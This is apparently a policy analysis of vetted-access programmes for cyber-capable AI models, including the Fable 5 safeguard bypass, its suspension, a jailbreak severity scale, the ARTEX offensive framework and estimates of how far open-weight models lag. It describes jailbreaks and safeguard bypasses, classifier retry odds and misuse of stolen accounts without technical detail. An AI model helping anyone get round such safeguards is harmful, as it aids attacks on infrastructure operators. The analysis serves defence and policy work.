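In August OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removes the external filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI recommends it for most defenders. Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. Individuals and organisations can apply. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company checks their identity, requires legal statements about how they will use the models, restricts them to approved uses and monitors their accounts.

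OpenAI measured the difference with an internal test of advanced requests, such as help with getting around a login or combining several exploits.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference to these requests because the model itself still refused them without the filters. This is evidence that training a model to refuse matters, even though filters usually act first.

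The test contains the kind of request that penetration testers make and most of a plant's security staff rarely need, so it does not show that Blue is useless. A fairer test would use incident response and malware analysis, the work OpenAI intends Blue for. On a different test, which involved finding and reporting flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributed this to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter, less detailed reports.

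Vetted users may also have to wait for a new model's more advanced functions. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it blocked exploit writing for the time being and said trusted Daybreak users would get more advanced functions later.

### Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April 2026, it gave selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. About 40 organisations had access at that point, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

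Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing and added more from time to time, in consultation with the US government. In June it let them upgrade to Mythos 5 if they agreed to let it keep their conversations for 30 days. It also promised a programme that security organisations could apply to join.

That programme is the Cyber Verification Program, which at first covered only Anthropic's less capable models. Since October it has also covered recent Mythos models and has had three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the tiers in detail.

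| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit writing | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure to test it; research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

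Applicants for Defense Access prove their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they use certain account protections. Applicants for Red Team Access must provide stronger evidence. An infrastructure operator's own testing team must show that it has an established security programme, that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and that the team has suitable experience or qualifications. The operator must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls the team's devices.

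Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Applicants must explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, and Anthropic says Defense Access suits most infrastructure operators.

No tier permits physical damage, extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system with traffic) or mass destruction of data or devices. Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked from work their tier allows, so a fair evaluation of the programme would measure false positives among its members as well as among the public.

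### Can a small utility get in?

The only technician at a small water company would need a paid Claude plan, an identity document and the company's registration details. The accounts must use multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. These conditions seem manageable, and Defense Access would cover most of what she does.

Timing is a harder problem, because if she applies only after an intruder has locked her out of the billing system, a two-day review could take up most of the emergency. At a larger company on an enterprise plan, an administrator must also turn on access for particular staff after Anthropic approves it. An operator that expects to need vetted access should get it and test it before an emergency.

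She also has to know that the programme exists and have time to use it. Local government IT teams often have few staff, ageing systems and unreliable funding for incident response (Hoodline, 2026). Anthropic has offered American states a $15 million package that includes free use, training and support, and California and Texas were among the first to join. The package may help small operators more than a lower threshold for admission would.

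The rules are stricter if the utility relies on a contractor. Approval for a contractor's own security work does not cover work for clients. The contractor must apply separately for each service, which takes about a week. The client may receive only finished results that the contractor's staff have reviewed.

A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can get Red Team Access only if it has at least two testers with professional certificates, has been registered as a business for at least a year and can show evidence of recent work. A sole trader with one certificate would not qualify, even if he had tested the same water plant safely for years.

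It is also unclear which tier he would need. Red Team Access covers authorised penetration testing, while Specialized Access covers testing critical infrastructure. Anthropic says Specialized Access is for systemically important systems, such as power grids, and a town's water plant is critical to the town but not obviously important to the whole country. An operator in this position should ask which tier applies before hiring someone whose work depends on the model.

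### Operators outside the United States

Foreign operators risk losing access for reasons that better documents cannot fix. On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Two weeks later the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners in Project Glasswing.

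The next model, Mythos 5.1, was also available only to a set of American organisations when it was released in September. The October rules for the Cyber Verification Program accept British and international testing credentials, so foreign firms can apparently apply. To get Specialized Access, however, a foreign grid operator would have to discuss its plans for testing its own network with a company that shares the review with the US government.

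OpenAI has been more open to at least some foreign defenders. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI would give EU cyber teams access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak to Challenge Anthropic’s Mythos in Cyber Defense*. But OpenAI is also American, so a similar order could apply to its models. After the June suspension, the SANS Institute described a company's most capable model as "something a government can switch off overnight". A foreign utility would be unwise to build its incident response around a single American model without a substitute ready.

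### Stolen and borrowed accounts

A vetted account is worth more to an attacker than an ordinary one because fewer of its requests are blocked. Attackers can get access by stealing a member's login, bribing an employee, setting up a company that looks legitimate or buying from an illegal reseller. Anthropic says people trying to copy its models often use thousands of fake accounts, so it is reasonable to expect organised attempts to get past identity checks.

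Both developers have tried to make account access harder to steal. Since September, OpenAI has required everyone with an individual Daybreak account to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that a fake website cannot imitate. For Defense Access, Anthropic requires organisations to replace, at least every seven days, the keys their software uses to access the model, so a thief can use a stolen key for at most a week before needing to steal its replacement. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys and will require members to use a phishing-resistant login.

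These measures work better against outsiders than against a dishonest member, who has passed the checks and owns the device. The developer depends on monitoring to guard against such a member. The limits of 75 and 25 users help a little by reducing the number of people who could misuse or lose the access. But if an organisation exceeds its limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its teams lose the special access until it removes someone. An organisation could therefore lose access just as it brings in extra staff to deal with an attack.

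Vetting can be worthwhile even if attackers steal some vetted accounts. In the earlier example, the invented provider's wide-margin classifier wrongly blocked 49,950 requests at a cost of $20 each. Suppose vetting exempts the users who send 40% of those requests, which saves about $400,000. Suppose also that attackers with stolen accounts get five malicious requests through, and that blocking a request would have prevented an attack in one case out of ten. Vetting is then worthwhile if the average attack does less than about $800,000 of harm. If 50 malicious requests get through, the break-even point falls to about $80,000.

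An attacker who steals a vetted account is probably more capable than most, so each attack may do much more harm than average. This supports Anthropic's decision to put the most dangerous work in a tier with few users and slow reviews. It also supports offering help with incident response to almost anyone who can prove their identity, since a thief gains less from that.

Vetting users does not control how the model behaves. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from both misuse and misalignment, in which a model may pursue something its user did not intend. It advises members to run security work in isolated environments without access to sensitive production systems. In a plant, a vetted agent should therefore run on a copy of the control network before anyone considers giving it access to the pumps.

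### Customers who refuse data retention

Monitoring requires records, and some customers don't want an AI company to keep any. An infrastructure owner may have good reason to object, because its conversations with the AI could include network diagrams and details of unrepaired flaws or an intrusion in progress. Anyone who stole those records could use them to plan an attack on the plant. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* also raises a concern about "potential government visibility".

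Anthropic says it keeps the Fable and Mythos records to detect new jailbreaks, catch attacks spread over many requests, and find false positives. Catching attacks spread over many requests is the strongest of these reasons. Anthropic promises to log every time an employee looks at the records, to delete them after 30 days in nearly all cases, and not to train models on them.

At first, organisations with zero data retention were "not currently eligible" for vetted access, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an application form for the programme. By July, Anthropic was suggesting that customers connecting directly to its models set up a separate workspace with retention switched on. This is a sensible compromise for a utility that can keep its most sensitive material out of that workspace, but incident response often involves that material.

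In September Anthropic announced another arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which the customer stores the records in its own cloud account and by default carries out any human review itself. Until that is ready, organisations exempt from retention can keep that exemption when they use the Cyber Verification Program for internal work. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) likewise warned that the company's more permissive models might come with limits on zero retention, especially when customers use them through another company's platform.

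Letting customers hold the records protects their secrets but weakens monitoring that relies on those records. If a dishonest employee misuses the tool, his own employer reviews the evidence. If an intruder controls the company's cloud account, he may be able to read or delete the records. Automated checks during the conversation avoid this problem, so they matter more for customers who keep their own records.

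### Who decides who may defend themselves

Supporters of vetting argue that it lets the provider know who is making a request, which a classifier usually cannot do. The provider can then block risky requests from the public while still allowing them from the people who need them most, and it knows whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong.

Critics object to private companies deciding who gets the best tools for protecting a hospital or a power station. The Stack called OpenAI's programme a "security club" with an "inner circle", and Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "cybersecurity's kingmakers" in a headline. OpenAI, which shares some of this concern, said in April that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and proposed clear, objective criteria that it could apply automatically.

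Objective criteria reduce favouritism, but the choice of criteria can still favour large organisations. Anthropic accepts an annual report, a security certificate or a paid programme for reporting flaws that has run for at least a year as evidence of an established security programme. Large companies tend to have these already. Infrastructure operators can point to a legal security obligation instead, which helps regulated utilities but not those too small for the regulations to cover.

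Both companies also sell security products. Anthropic uses Mythos 5.1 in Claude Security, which looks for flaws in customers' code. It does not yet let other firms offer products in which customers can instruct a model with reduced safeguards. This restriction has a safety reason, since Anthropic could not check who those customers were, but it also means that Anthropic sets the terms on which some of its competitors can use its models.

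Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days, but the programme's rules mention no appeal to anyone outside the company. Governments that want developers to vet defenders could ask for such an appeal, and for the number of rejected applicants by size and country, so that outsiders could check whether small and foreign utilities are getting access.

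## Responding when a safeguard is bypassed

Classifiers and vetting sometimes fail. When someone reports a bypass, the developer must decide whether to keep the model running while preparing a fix, and a government may overrule that decision. The suspension of Fable 5 is the best-documented example.

### How Fable 5 went offline and came back

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
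| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the US Treasury secretary that Amazon researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 26 June | The department allows selected American institutions to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

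*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon first told Anthropic about the bypass. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on a call about another matter, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

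The Commerce Department's letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The official reason, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy them. American export rules treat giving a foreigner access inside the United States as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, it shut down both models completely. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

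The two sides disagree about what led to the order. Fortune (2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks said Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company says that officials gave the company no details and only 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, and that it never refused to fix the problem. If the company's attitude was part of the reason for the order, other developers cannot tell from this case how serious a bypass must be before the government acts.

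### What the bypass unlocked

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, at least eight, could write the same demonstration.

If those results are right, the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker almost no uplift, because anyone could have got them from the open-weight model. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the security professionals' open letter in June made a similar argument. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report after Anthropic gave it to her, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's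 contents.

Fox Business, by contrast, reports that the bypass gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Amazon's public statement does not settle the matter. In it, the company said that governments often ask it about security risks and that it does not share the details. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks rather than on a phone call. He said that the department's testing centre, CAISI, is responsible for such assessments. S&P Global's (2026) account of the hearing contains no findings from that evaluation.

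Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the outputs in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the bypass itself. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* described the flaws the company had seen as previously known and relatively simple. Such flaws cannot reveal a more capable model's extra ability. A better test would use the bypass to look for flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no abilities unique to models of that level, but its account describes no such test.

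Officials had some reason to worry about a bypass. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, so a bypass that went far enough would have given the public access to abilities that Anthropic thought too dangerous to release. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos.

The exploit demonstration is also harder to dismiss than the flaws. Anthropic called the results routine defensive work, but its own rules for Fable 5 block exploit writing even for well-known flaws. The public accounts do not show whether the demonstration only crashed a program or came close to being a finished attack.

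### The new classifier

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company says that answers in the remaining cases may contain some information, but too little detail to help an attacker. The level of detail matters because attackers can try again. If 1% of attempts succeed and each is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of bypassing the classifier at least once, although so many attempts would also give Anthropic more activity to detect through monitoring.

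The 99% figure applies only to the technique that Amazon reported, and an attacker can change the technique. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, recommends that testers also reproduce variants of any reported bypass. It notes that the UK's AISI had taken only hours to bypass Fable 5's safeguards in single exchanges, and days to extend this to longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. Developers therefore can't infer much from fixing one bypass about how many others remain. Anthropic itself thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant.

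CAISI and the National Security Agency decided that Anthropic's first changes were not good enough, according to the official cited by Axios, and Anthropic made more. But Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be stronger than any competitor's and still too weak for the model they restrict. However, both are second-hand and come from an unnamed official and the company being tested.

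There is some independent evidence that the repaired model was well protected. In July the research organisation FAR.AI tested how much it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and one other model held, while those of the other two broke for under $300 each. Suspending one model can therefore remove a well-guarded product while poorly guarded ones stay on sale.

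Anthropic did not publish how many more harmless coding and debugging requests the new classifier would flag. Each extra percentage point of legitimate requests blocked would cost the invented provider in the earlier examples about $200,000. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris points out that coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, and argues that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5 and so have to work with the blocks in place.

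### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious a bypass was. In July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale scores a bypass on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large time saving for experts, with severe consequences |
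| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works for | A single flaw | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI it takes to turn the bypass into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher keeps it secret | Already public |

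The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the bypass gets level 0 and the assessor stops there. Otherwise, the assessor can raise the calculated level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include the lack of a quick fix, or the model having revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software.

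Anthropic illustrates the first axis, capability gain, with Log4Shell, a flaw from December 2021 that every scanner now detects. A bypass that got a model to find Log4Shell that month would have been rated more serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same bypass today would score zero for capability gain and get level 0, because attackers now have other ways to get the same output.

Anthropic's test results suggest that the Amazon bypass would also score zero for capability gain. The scale would then rate the finding "informational", even though it led to two models being taken offline for nearly three weeks. An official who believed the bypass had unlocked Mythos 5's abilities would give it a high score on the same axis. The scale could not have settled that disagreement, but it would have reduced much of it to one question that both sides could test.

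The moving baseline lets each developer give a bypass a low score because competitors' models offer the same help, even if attackers are using that help to do serious damage. A government that can set a rule for all developers therefore also needs to know how much harm the help does in total.

Adding the scores can also hide differences. A bypass that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on every axis, although the first gives experts a powerful new tool and the second is a minor nuisance. This could matter for operational technology (OT), because a bypass that helped with only one type of industrial controller would score low for breadth even if many water plants used that controller. Assessors would then have to use their power to raise the level.

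CNAS proposes a different set of four axes. Two resemble Anthropic's breadth and discoverability. The third is how dangerous the unlocked content is, and the fourth, "depth", is whether the bypass works for a single answer, a conversation or a long agentic task. Depth is a useful addition because an agentic offensive framework needs a bypass that keeps working for hours. CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a standing process for receiving and assessing reports. This would reduce a conflict of interest, since a developer that rates bypasses of its own model benefits from low scores.

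In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a system for rating safeguard bypasses, modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws. The system grades each bypass on how much capability an attacker gains, how easily they can deploy it, and its scope (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

### When to suspend and when to repair

A developer will normally try to fix a serious bypass. The harder decision is whether to keep the model available until the fix is ready.

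Suppose the invented provider needs three weeks for the repair and receives 1,000,000 requests during them, 1,000 of which are malicious. Its wide-margin classifier already blocks 49,950 legitimate requests. Suspending the service would leave the other 949,050 unanswered, which would cost about $19 million at $20 each. The benefit depends on how many malicious requests would otherwise get through, compared with the ten that would get through without a bypass.

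| Situation | Malicious requests that would get through | Break-even harm if 1 in 10 stopped requests prevents an attack | Break-even harm if 1 in 100 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a few people know the bypass | 60 | $3.2 million | $32 million |
| The bypass is public but works for only some tasks | 510 | $372,000 | $3.7 million |
| The bypass is public and works for every task | 1,000 | $190,000 | $1.9 million |

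The provider's other models may still be running during a suspension, as Anthropic's were in June. Legitimate users can switch to them, which makes the suspension less disruptive, but attackers can switch too, and if they do, the suspension prevents fewer attacks.

The most important facts to establish are these:

| Question | Answer that supports suspension | Answer that supports a narrow fix |
|---|---|---|
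| What does the bypass add? | Abilities that no other available model has | Results that other models can reproduce |
| How much does it unlock? | Many kinds of attack | One or two borderline tasks |
| Who has it? | Attackers are using it, or it is public | Only the researchers who reported it |
| How well does the fix work? | Testers keep finding close variants | Testers try variants and fail |
| What would defenders lose? | Little, because they have good substitutes | A tool that many of them rely on |

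The most important question is whether the bypass gives attackers anything they don't already have. If it doesn't, even a public bypass that works for everything does little harm. The public evidence on Fable 5 favoured a narrow fix. The government may have had unpublished evidence, and it could reasonably have wanted the model offline until someone had tested the bypass on harder flaws. But that would support a suspension of days with a review date, not an indefinite one. In the example, a two-day suspension would cost about $1.8 million instead of $19 million.

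The suspension also gave the government bargaining power, which probably helped CAISI and the National Security Agency get further fixes. The law firm Spencer Fane reports that Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded Anthropic's commitments to find and address security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. A law requiring these things could have achieved the same result without cutting off defenders.

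The case for suspending Mythos 5 was weaker. Its vetted users already worked without Fable 5's cybersecurity blocks, so a bypass of those blocks gave them nothing new. The government was also worried about which organisations had access. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list the government had approved, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If the problem was a few doubtful organisations, the government could have had them removed, as when Anthropic removed one telecommunications company at the government's request.

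The controls could do little to stop attackers from switching to other models. A month later, CAISI and AISI found that a new Chinese model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations in their tests, according to a letter by Khanna (2026), a member of Congress. A foreign intelligence service that lost access to Fable 5 would still have had such models, though possibly weaker ones.

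A government can also restrict a model without suspending it entirely. On 26 June the Commerce Department let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports. The permission covered their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Starting with such a list would have spared many defenders two weeks without the model, although small utilities and foreign operators would probably not have been on it. A developer can block a broad range of requests at first and narrow the block later, as Anthropic in effect did when it added the July classifier and then reduced interventions in September.

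Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard across the industry would halt all new releases of leading models, because they all have some narrow bypass. The argument holds for a rule that allows no bypass at all. A rule limited to models at the level of Mythos 5 would have affected few developers in June, but would affect more as other models reach that level.

The Commerce Department has not made a general rule from the episode. It used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Kessler said that these letters, unlike licence applications, do not require review by other departments, and that companies now know the department has tools to limit their models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has often used these letters for chip exports to China, but never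 this broadly. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Senator Mark Warner accepted that export restrictions on advanced models may sometimes be justified, but told CyberScoop that Congress should set clear and consistent rules for them.

Both responses depend on someone first reporting the bypass. Anthropic has started a programme for researchers to submit bypasses of Fable 5 and says it is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that developers must give outside researchers effective reporting channels. Researchers whose employers rely on a model may hesitate to report a minor gap if doing so could cause everyone to lose access to the model.

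## Judging how long withholding lasts and what operators gain from the delay

Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline because it ran the model on its own computers. In late 2026, the FBI and CISA warned about ARTEX, an agentic offensive framework. Its author could not disable copies that other people had already made.

### ARTEX before and after its withdrawal

The author, who writes in Chinese under the name Autumn-27, released ARTEX in late July 2026 as a free tool for authorised penetration testing. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that the FBI traced malicious use back to at least August, weeks after its release. On 7 October the security company CrowdStrike described attacks that used ARTEX, and the next day the author removed the code from the code-sharing site GitHub. In a message quoted by Cox, the author said the misuse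 ran "entirely counter to my original intent", denied any link with the attackers and announced that ARTEX would become closed source and receive no further updates.

Copies of ARTEX multiplied even after it was withdrawn. Users direct ARTEX's AI agents from a web page, or console, which many leave visible to the whole internet. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 visible consoles in crawl data from 1 June to 24 November, and that 7,596 of them first appeared after the withdrawal. The article describes this as the opposite of the slowdown that the withdrawal was supposed to bring.

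The figures do not show that the withdrawal failed, let alone backfired, because nobody knows how fast ARTEX would have spread if its author had left it online. It was already spreading quickly. The researchers found fewer than 10 new consoles a week in August but 831 in total by the time of the withdrawal, so nearly all must have appeared in September and early October.

| Period in 2026 | New consoles | Average per week |
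|---|---|---|
| August | Fewer than 50 | Fewer than 10 |
| 1 September to 8 October (estimated from the other figures) | About 800 | About 150 |
| After the withdrawal, to 24 November | 7,596 | About 1,130 |

The weekly number had therefore risen at least fifteenfold while the original code was still available. If the author had never withdrawn anything and the total had kept doubling every two weeks, there would have been about 8,500 consoles by 24 November, 90% of them from after 8 October, which is almost exactly what the researchers found.

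The withdrawal may have slowed the spread of ARTEX. Under steady doubling, about 2,500 consoles would have appeared in the last week, but the actual number stayed between 900 and 1,300 a week. Another possible explanation is that most people who wanted ARTEX already had it.

Publicity could also explain much of the jump. CrowdStrike's report came out a day before the withdrawal, and someone posted an English translation of ARTEX on the day of the withdrawal. By 24 November, GitHub users had made more than 6,900 copies of the translation. To separate these causes, researchers would need a similar framework that received the same attention but stayed online.

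Many of the consoles belong to security researchers and hired testers. The count is based on internet addresses, so a console that moved to a new address counted twice, and the median console stayed visible for only eight days. But the count leaves out every console whose owner hid it from the public internet, as a careful attacker would.

A second count is much lower. In early November, Lake (2026) reported in *ARTEX* that the internet-scanning company Censys had detected 1,465 computers running exposed copies. The two counts are compatible because Censys took a snapshot, while the other researchers counted every console they saw over nearly six months. If about 1,130 consoles appear each week and a typical one lasts eight days, a scan on any one day should find roughly 1,300.

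TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that about 650 of the 1,465 copies belonged to two groups of identically configured machines, which leaves about 815 distinct installations. Censys found that 155 of the 1,465 also ran at least one tool that attackers commonly use. Censys stressed that not all the copies were malicious, although TechRadar's opening describes them that way. The 155 are not a count of attackers either, because penetration testers use many of the same tools and some attackers keep theirs on other machines.

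Even an exact count of attackers would be a poor measure of harm, because one user can attack many organisations. CrowdStrike linked a single group to an ARTEX campaign against more than 200 organisations, and the group planted malware at nine of them.

The people who still distribute ARTEX give different reasons. Racem accepts that the harm the FBI describes is real, but argues that deleting one copy achieves nothing when others exist. Jiwoo Jung thinks defenders need to understand these tools and recognise them in use. On 3 November a user told Jung that someone had attacked their service with ARTEX, and asked him to take the project down or restrict it until it had safeguards. Jung kept it online, pointed to terms that allow only authorised use, and suggested working with the police.

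Everyone who hosts a copy can reason as Racem does, so every copy stays up. Shevlane and Dafoe saw the same weakness in the publication of AI research. GitHub could remove all the copies on its own site at once. Private copies would remain, but attackers who can't repair software themselves would lose the easiest place to find maintained versions. Jung's reason is a better argument for giving the code to security companies than for giving it to everyone.

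Either step would have achieved more in July. By the time the author acted, ARTEX had been public for about ten weeks.

### Replacing the framework or the model

An attacker who could not get ARTEX could use other frameworks, of which CISA and the NCSC between them name seven. All of them need a language model, so a developer's refusal could in principle hinder every one, but attackers also have several ways to replace a model.

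According to Martin, the NCSC attributes the falling cost of AI-assisted attacks largely to the spread of these frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets a customer's software use a company's hosted model. An illegal reseller sells that access without permission, so the buyer never has to pass the company's checks.

| Substitute | How far it trails the strongest models | Safeguards the attacker still faces | Who can cut off access |
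|---|---|---|---|
| A competitor's hosted model | Varies, sometimes hardly at all | The competitor's own | The competitor |
| A closed model bought through a reseller | Not at all, if the reseller has the strongest one | The developer's filters and monitoring, though weaker ones if the reseller has a vetted account | The developer, once it finds the accounts |
| An open-weight model | Several months | Training to refuse, which users can remove | Nobody, after the download |

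Developers therefore need different responses to resellers and open-weight models. A developer can find and close a reseller's accounts, and identity checks make new ones more expensive to open. Neither measure affects open-weight models. Closing resellers' accounts is still worthwhile, because otherwise an attacker can use the strongest model on the day of its release and the restriction causes no delay.

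Attackers can use more than one substitute for a withheld tool. In a campaign against South Korean financial institutions, the intruder ran ARTEX mainly on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek but also used Claude Code and Grok, according to TechRadar. If one of them had refused a request, the intruder would probably have lost little more than the time needed to ask another.

### How far open-weight models trail

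The lag between closed and open-weight models limits how long withholding can work. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) estimated that the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

The estimate uses a cybersecurity version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare this with GPT-5.4, released in March, which scored 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April, which scored 162. This puts the best open-weight model about six or seven months behind the best closed models, which had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

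Epoch AI measured the lag back from October, when it published the estimate. GLM-5.3 was already available by mid-September, so the lag at its release was closer to five or six months. The lag shrinks whenever a strong open-weight model appears, then grows until the next one. An operator estimating how much time is left should therefore consider the likely date of the next release as well as the average lag.

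AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the lag differently, by comparing release dates. It tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on AISI's simulated networks. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, one of the simulated networks, it got only as far as a model from November 2025. AISI concluded that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

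| Estimate | Open-weight model | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | 4 months |
| AISI, July, simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 5 months |

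The last row comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026). In July, AISI could not tell whether open-weight developers would match the large jump that closed models had made in the spring. The December results show that they did, about as quickly as they had caught up before. Neither model completed the hardest network.

Comparisons of general ability can understate how long a restriction protects operators. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the leading closed models in general ability on 3 December. An operator who used that figure would expect about three months of protection from a restriction that may provide five.

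The lag can also differ between parts of an attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on AISI's short tasks, but on The Last Ones, a simulated network, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best even then. The ability to complete a long attack seems harder for open-weight models to copy than individual skills, although AISI treats its simulated networks as weaker evidence because it used fewer of them. If the pattern holds, withholding delays autonomous attacks longer than it delays help for a skilled person.

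An attacker who switches to an open-weight model may also save money. AISI put the cost of a full run on a simulated network at about $85 with either of the two closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with a closed model. Each attempt would be less likely to succeed, but an attacker targeting thousands of poorly defended organisations might still get into more of them with the cheaper model.

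### How long withholding Mythos Preview worked

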